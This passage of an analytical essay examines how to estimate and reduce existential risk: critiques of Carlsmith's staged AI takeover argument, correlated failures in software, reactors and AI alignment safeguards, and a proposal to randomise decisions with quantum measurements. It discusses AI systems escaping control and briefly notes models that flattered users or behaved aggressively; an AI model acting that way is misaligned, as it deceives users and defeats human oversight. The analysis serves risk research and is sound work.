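The table also suggests what each side would fund. On Carlsmith's figures, the best targets are alignment research and containment, meaning measures that stop a failure from growing, such as reliable ways to shut systems down. On the superforecasters' figures, containment is the best target, followed by measures that prevent large failures, such as stricter testing before release. Both sides therefore have reason to fund containment, though the superforecasters would presumably spend less on AI risk overall, since they think it is smaller.

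They also have more reason to protect whatever containment already exists. If it failed completely and disempowerment became certain, their total would rise 20-fold, compared with 2.5-fold for Carlsmith. These preferences depend on the assumption about odds, because if halving the probability of any premise took the same effort, neither side's figures would give it a reason to favour one stage over another.

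The superforecasters' medians for the stages multiply to about 0.2%, but their median answer for the whole argument was 1%. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each person's product. Suppose three people estimate two stages. One says 10% and 50%, another says 50% and 10%, and the third says 10% for both. The median for each stage is 10%, and these multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 5%, 5% and 1%, with a median of 5%.

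Some individual answers are harder to explain. In the first round, one superforecaster's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, but their overall answer was 15%. Another's multiplied to 0.007%, but their overall answer was 5%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the report's original reviewers, gave probabilities that multiply to 44% and an overall answer of 65%, and raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern. A gap like this is a reason for a forecaster to recheck both numbers, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

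The superforecasters also answered a question with fewer stages. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2.4%. Part of the difference from 1% must come from the later date.

### Listing what must go right

Soares also objects that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong but never what must go right. In his example, humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the danger seriously. Someone trying to be uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival only 22.5%. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. He uses them to show that whichever outcome is split into a list of required stages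 will tend to look unlikely.

Carlsmith had included a "positive" version of his argument, but Soares doesn't think it helps. That version treats each premise as another chance to avoid the catastrophe, so it is the same calculation in reverse and must give about a 95% chance of avoiding it.

In a reply published with Soares's comments, Carlsmith called the three-requirement version helpful but said that humanity might survive without meeting all three, for instance if the problem proved easy despite little time to prepare. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one requirement was not met, its total chance of survival would be 38% instead of 22.5%.

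Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, makes a related criticism. He compares the problem to a board game in which players look for a position from which they can expect to win. Humanity has to reach a state where nobody is likely to deploy a dangerous system. He thinks asking how one system might cause a disaster makes people forget how many developers there could be. In an invented example, if ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoided it would be about 60%.

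Lifland's probabilities for the premises multiply to 30%. He gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for timelines (65%) and catastrophe (95%), so the whole difference between their totals comes from the other four premises. Carlsmith objected that a full account of success would have to cover many other things, including human misuse of AI. Lifland agreed that such an account would be harder to give, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

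An analyst can check the estimates by writing both lists, because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Someone who accepted 5% from Carlsmith's list and 22.5% from Soares's would have 72.5% left over, so at least one list must leave out routes or contain probabilities that are too low. The analyst can't tell which from this check, but has a reason not to treat either product as the full answer.

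### What the reviewers' answers have in common

The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Reviewers who thought one premise likely tended to think the others likely too. A 2023 calculation found that 13 of the 15 correlations between their answers to the six premises were positive.

A result this lopsided would happen about 0.4% of the time if the correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative. But they aren't independent, and there were only about a dozen reviewers. The calculation also left out one reviewer and filled in missing numbers for Soares. Its author advised readers to put almost no trust in it.

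The pattern is still plausible. Someone who believes that commercial pressure usually outweighs caution will probably expect companies both to build powerful systems and to deploy them too early. Someone unsure about this should become more confident in it after supposing that the early premises are true, and should then raise the later probabilities. But a correlation between people's answers to different premises doesn't show that the events themselves are linked, because some reviewers may simply be more pessimistic than others.

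### The early premises in late 2026

The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. AI systems work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Companies spend many billions of dollars a year trying to make them more capable. It is still not certain that today's systems fully meet Carlsmith's definition, especially the requirement that they understand what power would gain them. Some people who think a takeover is fairly likely still give the incentives premise only 90% to 95%, because another kind of system might turn out to be more competitive.

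Setting both premises to 100% without changing the other probabilities would raise Carlsmith's original total from 5% to 10%, and the product of the superforecasters' medians from 0.2% to 0.3%. But keeping the other probabilities fixed would be the error Yudkowsky describes, because Carlsmith's probabilities for the later stages covered worlds in which powerful AI might not arrive until the 2060s. Early arrival leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, and Soares told Carlsmith that he would be much more hopeful if such AI came after 2070.

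Today's systems are also evidence about the third premise, but people disagree about what they show. Bentham's Bulldog describes the models built so far as nice and friendly. Harms points to models that flattered users or behaved aggressively, and thinks the rest seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. An analyst updating Carlsmith's estimate in 2026 would therefore have to re-estimate the probabilities of the last four premises rather than just remove the first two from the product.

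### When the ranking is still right

An analyst choosing between stages of one path can still rank programmes correctly when the total probability is wrong. Halving the probability of any stage halves the path's risk, so errors in the stage probabilities don't change the ranking as long as the analyst knows by what proportion each programme would reduce the probability of its stage.

The ranking can be wrong if those effects depend on the stage probabilities. Suppose the analyst states probabilities of 80%, 80% and 10% for the path whose true probabilities are 95%, 95% and 2%. Suppose also that the same budget could either divide the odds of the first stage by eight or halve the odds of the third.

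| Use of the budget | Cut in risk on the stated figures | True cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the odds of the first stage by eight | 58% | 26% |
| Halve the odds of the third stage | 47% | 49% |

The analyst would choose the first stage, although work on the third would lower the risk almost twice as much. Underestimating the probability of a nearly certain stage makes it seem easier to prevent than it is. If all six stages had a 95% probability and the analyst estimated 80% for each, the analyst would overestimate the reductions in risk but still rank the stages correctly, because the error would be the same at every stage.

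Comparisons with other risks do need the right total probability. Two people who agree about which stage of an AI takeover to work on could still disagree about whether to work on AI or pandemics, because they differ on how likely a takeover is overall.

The whole list of stages might also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

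P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it isn't. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the risk in that case is also one in 1,000, the full probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The same reasoning limits what a ranking of stages can achieve. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 0.2%, but there is a 10% chance that the list of stages is wrong about how the catastrophe would happen, and the risk in that case is 5%. The full risk is then 0.68%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the case where the list is wrong. If halving the probability of a listed stage does nothing in that case, it lowers the full risk by only 13%, which is less than a programme would achieve by cutting the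 risk by 20% however the catastrophe happened.

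## Stages that fail together

A government that is too disorganised to inspect its laboratories will probably also be slow to notice an outbreak and bad at distributing food afterwards. A condition like this, which makes several stages more likely at once, is called a common cause. It can make the total risk many times higher than an estimate that treats the stages as independent, and it can change which programme lowers that risk most.

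### One world in ten

Suppose that a virus will kill everyone unless prevention, response or resilience stops it. In one possible world in ten, institutions are weak and each of the three defences fails with a probability of 80%. In the other nine, institutions are strong and each defence fails with a probability of 10%. Within either kind of world, the three failures are independent. (All these numbers are invented.)

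Out of 10,000 possible worlds, 1,000 have weak institutions, and each of the three defences fails 80% of the time in those worlds. In the 9,000 worlds with strong institutions, each fails 10% of the time. All three therefore fail in 512 of the worlds with weak institutions and 9 of the others, so the true risk is 521 in 10,000, or 5.2%. Each defence fails 17% of the time overall (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), and treating the failures as independent would give a risk of 0.17³, or 0.5%, less than a tenth of the true figure.

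The chain rule gives the right answer if each probability takes the earlier failures into account.

| Event | Worlds remaining | Probability, given the earlier failures | Share of remaining worlds with weak institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | | 10% |
| Prevention fails | 1,700 | 17% | 47% |
| Response also fails | 730 | 43% | 88% |
| Resilience also fails | 521 | 71% | 98% |

The product of 0.17, 0.43 and 0.71 is 5.2%. In this example, the failure of prevention is evidence that institutions are weak, and weak institutions make the response more likely to fail, even though the failure of prevention does not itself damage the response. Forecasters who don't adjust for such evidence make the first error that Yudkowsky lists.

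Few experts could estimate the 43% directly. It is probably easier to estimate how likely institutions are to be weak, and how often each defence would fail whether or not they are weak, then calculate the 43% from those estimates. Weak institutions deserve attention even if they are unlikely. If the chance of weak institutions were only 1%, that case would still account for 84% of the risk.

### How the priorities change

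The table compares four programmes. The third column shows the cut in risk an analyst would predict by multiplying the three overall failure rates as if the failures were independent.

| Programme | Overall failure rate | Predicted cut in risk | True cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve one defence's failure rate where institutions are strong | 17% to 12.5% for one defence | 26% | 0.9% |
| Cut one defence's failure rate from 80% to 60% where institutions are weak | 17% to 15% for one defence | 12% | 25% |
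| Halve one defence's failure rate everywhere | 17% to 8.5% for one defence | 50% | 50% |
| Halve the chance that institutions are weak | 17% to 13.5% for all three | 50% | 49% |

The first programme might be extra training for laboratories that are already well run. It prevents many accidents, but almost none that would have led to extinction, because in worlds with well-run laboratories the other two defences would usually have worked. If the training improves prevention, the first probability in the chain falls from 17% to 12.5%. The second then rises from 43% to 55% and the third from 71% to 75%, because a failure of prevention is now stronger evidence of weak institutions. The product is still about 5.2%.

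Halving the probability of one stage therefore halves the total risk only if the later conditional probabilities stay the same. They stay the same under the third programme because it works equally well in both kinds of world.

The table doesn't show that reforming institutions is the best use of money, because it leaves out cost and nobody has a reliable way to halve the chance that institutions are weak. Making one defence more robust could reduce the risk as much. If its failure rate where institutions are weak fell from 80% to 40%, the total risk would also fall by 49%. A town's emergency food supply, for example, is more robust if the town has already stored the food than if several governments would have to agree to ship it.

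### Programmers who make the same mistakes

People who work separately can still fail on the same problems. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program independently. A computer would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions rarely make mistakes on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. The researchers compared its answers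 with those of another program that they had already tested heavily.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from one another, but programs from different universities shared faults. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

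They were careful not to generalise from one short program. However, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same pattern when AI systems wrote the programs. The researchers varied the model, the software that ran it and the programming language. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests were then run on a million more. Two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

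Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, and groups of three failed an average of 131 times. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

The choice of model may matter more than the choice of language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models helped somewhat, since the share was below 30% when the same model had written every program.

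Defences against extinction are less likely than these programs to contain the same mistake. The programmers were all solving the same problem, while a laboratory's safety rules and a refuge's food supply do different jobs and need different skills. But the defences may still depend on the same government or budget.

### Spare parts that fail together

Reactor engineers have studied shared failures for decades because their safety systems rely on backup equipment. A second pump helps if the first wears out by chance, but not if a mechanic has set both pumps wrongly.

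The NRC's *Issue 145* estimates how much common-cause failures add to the risk of core damage at five American nuclear plants. When analysts removed these failures from their calculations, the estimated frequency of core damage fell by 12% at one plant, 59% at another, and about a third on average. The true share could be larger, because the calculations did not include every common cause.

Many common-cause failures have ordinary causes. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (1999) reviews records from 1980 to 1995. Staff at different plants had put too much or too little lubricant on circuit breakers. Other failures followed design changes that nobody had reviewed closely enough. In one case, workers checking fuel chemistry simultaneously drained the tanks that fed all the emergency diesel generators.

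The records contain about 1,300 common-cause events, including partial failures, and about 12,000 independent failures. So common causes produced about a tenth of the recorded events, but they accounted for about a third of the estimated risk at the five plants. The two figures cover different plants, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap makes sense because backup parts stop most independent failures from doing harm.

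Staff discovered most common-cause problems before an emergency. They would find a defect in one part during a test, check its twin and find the same defect. Failures that completely disabled every part in a group became steadily rarer over the period.

A natural disaster can also defeat several defences at once. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and caused a tsunami that flooded backup generators. Multiplying the separate chances of losing grid power and losing the generators would have understated the risk of losing both. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that no single hazard should be able to challenge every layer of defence at the same time, according to *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by the British pro-nuclear group SONE.

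Extinction researchers have no comparable records, but they can ask the same questions as the NRC, which looks for what the parts have in common, such as their design, maintenance, surroundings or operating procedures. Someone reviewing a country's pandemic defences could check whether its laboratories, hospitals and food stores all rely on one electricity grid, one foreign supplier or one ministry.

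### Safeguards for AI

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also ask whether techniques for AI alignment would fail together. No single technique is fully reliable, so developers plan to combine several. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail one time in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

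Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a very rapid jump in AI capabilities. The techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods were vulnerable to almost all the same conditions. Dung and Mai therefore think research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own.

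The institutions example supports this advice. A fourth defence like the other three would fail 17% of the time overall and lower the risk from 5.2% to 4.1%. A fourth defence that instead failed half the time, regardless of the state of institutions, would lower the risk to 2.6%.

The evidence for shared failures is weaker here than for software or reactors. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they judged each technique's weaknesses by argument rather than experiment. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition also may not always fail together when it occurs. The comparison mostly covers ways of training and designing AI systems. It leaves out methods such as monitoring deployed AI systems, which Dung and Mai consider promising as extra layers because they work so differently.

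### Underlying risk factors

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "underlying risk factor" for anything that weakens humanity's defences, even if it couldn't cause extinction by itself. Examples include poor global governance and a regional war, which can make countries less willing to cooperate against other dangers. Some factors develop without any dramatic event. For instance, as countries specialise and depend more on one another, survivors of a catastrophe may find it harder to manage alone.

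Ord arrived at a similar idea through his earlier work on global health. Researchers can estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease. Ord similarly asks how much existential risk would disappear without some underlying condition. He guesses that eliminating war between great powers this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, more than 100 times his estimate for all natural risks combined.

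Ord's figure is a personal judgement, but the method lets analysts compare a risk factor directly with a particular risk. In the institutions example, making institutions strong in every world would lower the risk from 5.2% to 0.1%, a cut of 98%. These shares can't be added up, because perfecting any one of the three defences would cut the same risk by 100%. Similarly, part of Ord's tenth is presumably the danger of nuclear war, which an analyst may already have counted under its own heading.

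One failure can also cause the next. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened in 1977, when two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a terrorist attack had closed another airport and diverted its flights to Tenerife. Separate routes for taxiing and take-off would have prevented the collision, but the airport was too congested to use them. Similarly, one global catastrophe could leave humanity unable to survive a second.

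This difference affects priorities. Suppose institutions are the same in every world, but each failure damages the next defence, so that the stage probabilities are again 17%, 43% and 71%. Lowering the first to 12.5% would cut the total risk by 26%, compared with 0.9% in the earlier example. An analyst can't tell which case applies from the three probabilities alone, and has to find out why the later defences fail.

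Sometimes the remedy is easy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Improving global governance is much harder, and it may also help a crisis spread by bringing countries closer together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether additional effort should go to particular risks, whole classes of risk or underlying factors.

### Helping at one stage and harming at another

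A defence can also weaken another defence, as when traffic restrictions during a pandemic slow research on a treatment.

In the earlier comparison of risks, an engineered pandemic had a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of then becoming global and a 5% chance of then killing everyone, for a total of 0.1%. If restrictions halve the chance of global spread to 10% and nothing else changes, the total falls to 0.05%. If the restrictions also slow research, and this raises the chance that a global pandemic kills everyone from 5% to 7%, the total is 0.07%. The restrictions still help, and they would increase the risk of extinction only if they more than doubled that last chance. Exempting medical researchers and their supplies might avoid most of the harm to research.

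Restrictions could also have benefits outside the pandemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that they might happen to obstruct people who are planning an attack.

Punishing laboratories for accidents gives them a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide an accident while there is still time to contain it. Suppose that harsher penalties cut the chance of an escape by 20%, but concealment makes an escaped virus 30% more likely to spread worldwide. Since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, the risk of extinction from an escaped virus rises by 4%. An analyst who counted only escapes would call the penalties a success. Rewarding prompt reports, or punishing concealment more severely than the accident itself, could change the result.

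Better shelters might make leaders more willing to start a nuclear war, because they would expect more of their people to survive it. Shelters that halved the chance of such a war killing everyone would increase the total risk only if they also more than doubled the chance of war. Ord thinks reactions like this usually cancel only part of the safety gained, unless a measure seems far more protective than it is.

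## The separate proposal to split the timeline with quantum randomness

In 2022, Sempere proposed letting quantum measurements decide important choices. This proposal shares the phrase "splitting the timeline" with the argument about stages, but the two ideas are different. If parallel histories exist, the proposal would make them less likely to all end the same way, without changing the chance of extinction within any one of them.

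### Many worlds and branch weight

In quantum mechanics, a photon (a particle of light) that meets a half-silvered mirror enters a state that combines passing through the mirror with bouncing off it. Detectors on the two paths always show one result or the other. In many textbook accounts, the measurement collapses the combined state into one result at random. In the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the state never collapses. Both results occur, but each observer experiences only one, as Odom (2026) explains in *The Quantum Many-Worlds Interpretation, Simply Told*. The observers are then in separate branches and can't communicate.

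Each branch has a weight, which is the squared size of its coefficient in the quantum state of the universe. The weights add up to 1, so if ordinary quantum mechanics gives a result a probability of one third, the branches with that result have a combined weight of one third. Lev Vaidman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), calls weight the "measure of existence", though people in a branch with very little weight would feel just as real as anyone else. His principle is that we care about future branches in proportion to their weights. Someone who follows it will make much the same decisions as someone who believes that only one result happens, at random.

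Counting branches doesn't work, because there is no exact moment at which one world becomes two. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) notes that even supporters of the many-worlds interpretation accept that the number of branches isn't mathematically well defined.

Most physicists prefer other interpretations to many worlds. In a 2025 survey by the journal Nature of more than 1,100 researchers, 15% favoured many worlds and 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach. 24% thought their favourite was correct, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. Sempere thinks many worlds is right but accepts that the proposal would be useless otherwise.

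### How the proposal works

If someone uses a quantum measurement to choose the colour of a house, the colour will differ between branches, but the same asteroid will hit both. Sempere therefore wants to randomise choices important enough to affect whether humanity survives.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 50%. If every branch shares the same fate, the chance that at least one survives is 50%. If a quantum measurement instead creates two branches of equal weight whose fates are independent, the chance that both go extinct is 25%, so the chance that at least one survives is 75%. The people in each branch still have a 50% chance of surviving.

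This example assumes that the outcome is already fixed but unknown. A commenter on Sempere's post made the assumption clearer with an artificial case. In a simplified version, humanity will survive only if a certain distant digit of pi, which nobody has calculated yet, is even. The digit is the same in every branch, so either all branches survive or none do. If a quantum coin chooses between two such digits, one branch's fate depends on the first digit and the other's on the second, so the chance that at least one branch survives is 75%.

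The fates don't have to be fully independent. If their correlation is ρ, the chance that at least one of the two branches survives is 75% − 25% × ρ, so even a correlation of 0.6 would raise it from 50% to 60%. Sempere imagines splitting the timeline many times. Ten branches with independent fates would have a 99.9% chance of at least one survivor. (These correlations are between whole histories, unlike the common causes that link stages within one history.)

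Sempere describes two ways to do this. The first, general randomisation, adds quantum randomness to many decisions in the hope that some of them turn out to matter. For example, the website random.org could base its random numbers on quantum effects, or developers could make quantum randomness available to cryptocurrency contracts. Sempere guesses that such projects might each need less than $10 million in initial funding, and thinks they could also help against human-made risks that nobody has foreseen.

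Targeted randomisation applies to a few large decisions. If a catastrophe seemed close and two incompatible plans looked about equally good, people could use a quantum measurement to choose between them. Sempere's examples include large donor lotteries and a grantmaker's decision whether to invest in OpenAI.

The equipment for making decisions with quantum randomness already exists. The physicist Sean Carroll describes a phone app called Universe Splitter in *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, a book excerpt on Literary Hub. The user types in two options, the app contacts a laboratory in Switzerland, and the path of a photon there selects one. Sempere reports that ESPR, a summer programme for students, used quantum randomness to decide some admissions, probably in 2019.

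The main drawback, apart from inconvenience, is worse decisions, because people often know which option is better. Suppose one plan carries a 40% risk of extinction, another carries a 60% risk, and the two risks are independent. Choosing the safer plan everywhere gives every branch a 60% chance of survival. Choosing between the plans with a quantum coin raises the chance that at least one branch survives to 76%, but lowers the average chance of survival to 50%. Sempere had not worked out how the proposal would affect existential catastrophes other than extinction.

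### A quantum coin for AI policy

Another commenter considered a government deciding whether to speed up AI research. One choice leads to a 98% risk of catastrophe and the other to no risk, but nobody knows which is which, so the risk looks like 49% either way.

If the government uses a quantum coin, each policy gets half of the total weight. The half with the right policy survives for certain, and the other half has a 98% chance of catastrophe. The table assumes that the government would otherwise make the same choice in every branch, and that the 98% also reflects ignorance about fixed facts.

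| | Same policy in every branch | Quantum coin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the weight that survives | 51% | 51% |
| Chance that at least half the weight survives | 51% | 100% |
| Chance that at least half the weight is lost | 49% | 98% |
| Chance that all the weight survives | 51% | 2% |

This makes it even more likely than independent branches would that something survives, because the two policies have nearly opposite results. But it also makes a catastrophe somewhere almost certain. The commenter pointed out that anyone who thinks it is good in itself for humanity to survive in some branch may also have to think it is bad in itself for humanity to die in some branch. Sempere agreed that the proposal replaces uncertainty about whether the outcome will be good or bad with near-certainty of a mixture.

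### Would some branches survive anyway?

The same commenter thought it astronomically unlikely that splitting the timeline would determine whether any branch survived, because there are so many branches already. Even someone who thought all of them might end in extinction should be very unsure how many would survive. One extra split at most doubles that number, which would rarely change it from zero to at least one.

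Sempere replied that quantum events seldom affect large-scale ones, so nearly all of this huge number of branches may share the same fate. The exceptions would be very strange. In Sempere's example, the first few researchers to work out how to build artificial general intelligence all die of aneurysms, until the world notices and forms a government to ban the research. The commenter answered that when people are unsure enough about a decision to consider flipping a quantum coin, fairly ordinary branches will already exist in which they choose each option. Sempere thought this would require a quantum event to influence the decision, which becomes less likely as the decision gets closer.

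The commenter has some support from physics. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue that all the randomness people deal with in practice comes from quantum events. They calculate how quantum uncertainty grows in a game of billiards. At the first collision, the uncertainty in where the balls meet is far smaller than an atom. Each collision multiplies it by about 70, and after eight it is as large as a ball's radius, so quantum effects help determine which ball is hit next. For molecules in air or water, one collision is enough for this to happen.

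They also consider an ordinary coin toss. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a thousandth of a second, which they trace to the random motion of molecules in water. In their example, this changes the toss by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. They call this a plausibility argument, and it leaves out many details. If the argument is right, an ordinary coin toss can also split the timeline, without a laboratory.

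Molecular motion may also affect the weather. Simulations in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) suggest that it can alter the largest eddies in a turbulent flow within about the time such an eddy takes to turn over. In *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026), copies of a simplified flow that start out identical, with only their thermal noise differing, eventually diverge even at the largest scales. The atmosphere is much more complicated than these models.

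Human reproduction also makes branches diverge. Random molecular motion probably affects how parents' DNA recombines in eggs and sperm, so different branches will come to contain different people. A commenter whom Sempere quotes expected this to change society substantially within a few hundred years at most. That may be too slow for a danger that arrives in ten years, because the people who differ between branches would still be children. But the commenter also thought that noise in the brain could change some crucial decisions within years.

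Still, two histories can both end in extinction even if they differ in their weather, their leaders and most of their people. Sempere compares some extinction risks to the industrial revolution, which small accidents would probably not have prevented. Small accidents also might not prevent an AI system from escaping human control if many companies are racing to build AI.

But this reply also makes the proposal harder to carry out. If a danger would survive thousands of accidental differences between histories, one randomised investment probably won't stop it either. Sempere suspects that the choice would have to be very large, such as whether to shut down OpenAI, and doubts that anyone could arrange that. If a danger depends on small events, as a nuclear war might depend on one officer's reading of a false alarm, ordinary noise has probably already given different branches different fates.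 The proposal therefore adds most when a decision is important enough to change the outcome but ordinary noise would almost never change the decision. Such decisions probably exist, but people often make them firmly because one option looks clearly better, and randomising would then give some branches the option that looks worse.

Sempere later added a note to the post. The note begins "No longer as excited" and cites the objection about the number of branches and the point about DNA.

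### What someone would have to value

The proposal doesn't raise the expected share of the weight that survives. Carroll argues that this share should count, rather than the number of branches. He imagines a machine that does nothing but measure electrons, splitting the universe each time. If every branch counted in full, each measurement would double total wellbeing, and turning on the machine would be the best thing anyone had ever done, even though it wouldn't affect anyone's life. Carroll prefers to think of a split as cutting the existing universe into slices, each with less weight than the original.

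Carroll's machine is a good reason not to count branches equally, but it doesn't show that value must be proportional to weight. The philosopher Huw Price questions this step in *Decisions, Decisions* (2008). In a single world, we can give little thought to an unlikely victim because that victim probably won't exist. If many worlds is true, the victim does exist, and Price argues that the pain is real however little weight the branch has. He thinks a reasonable person might treat the people in future branches as a group and care about how benefits and harms are distributed among them. For instance, someone might buy lottery tickets so that one future self is certain to win, at a trivial cost to the others.

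The physicist Adrian Kent lists several such preferences in *One world versus many* (2009), including that of a person who mainly wants the best possible future to happen somewhere. Supporters of the interpretation have proposed rules of rational choice that forbid this preference, but Kent finds it coherent. Price and Kent both criticise attempts to explain probability in many worlds, and they use these cases partly to show that the interpretation has a problem. They don't recommend randomising decisions about extinction.

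The proposal matters only to someone who thinks the survival of half the total weight is worth more than half as much as the survival of all of it. If full survival is worth 1, no survival is worth 0 and half survival is worth v, then in the example with the 50% risk, a shared fate is worth 0.5 and two independent branches are worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × v. The branches are worth more only if v is above 0.5. The AI policy example gives the same threshold. If the coin sometimes selects a plan with a 60% risk instead of one with a 40% risk, as in the earlier example, v has to be above about 0.69.

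Sempere compares the attitude to wanting at least one member of your family to survive a disaster, even if that lowers the expected number of survivors. The discussion post *quantum versus logical bombs* makes a similar case with a doomsday machine that will spare humanity only if a distant digit of pi is zero. For €5, someone can replace the digit with a quantum trigger, which is certain to spare humanity in branches with a tenth of the total weight. The post suggests that most people would pay, because losing everything seems much worse than an undetectable loss of weight.

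A commenter there compared the choice to one between a 90% chance of losing all of ten inhabited planets and the certain loss of nine. Many people would choose to save one planet for certain. One reason to do so is that its survivors could resettle the others, but this reason doesn't apply to branches, because people in one branch can never reach another.

The post also asks whether the trade would still be worthwhile if only a twentieth, a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the weight survived. Someone who would accept even a tiny amount has little reason to split the timeline, because some branches with very little weight probably survive already. The proposal makes more sense for someone who wants a substantial share of the weight to survive and would accept a lower chance that all of it does.
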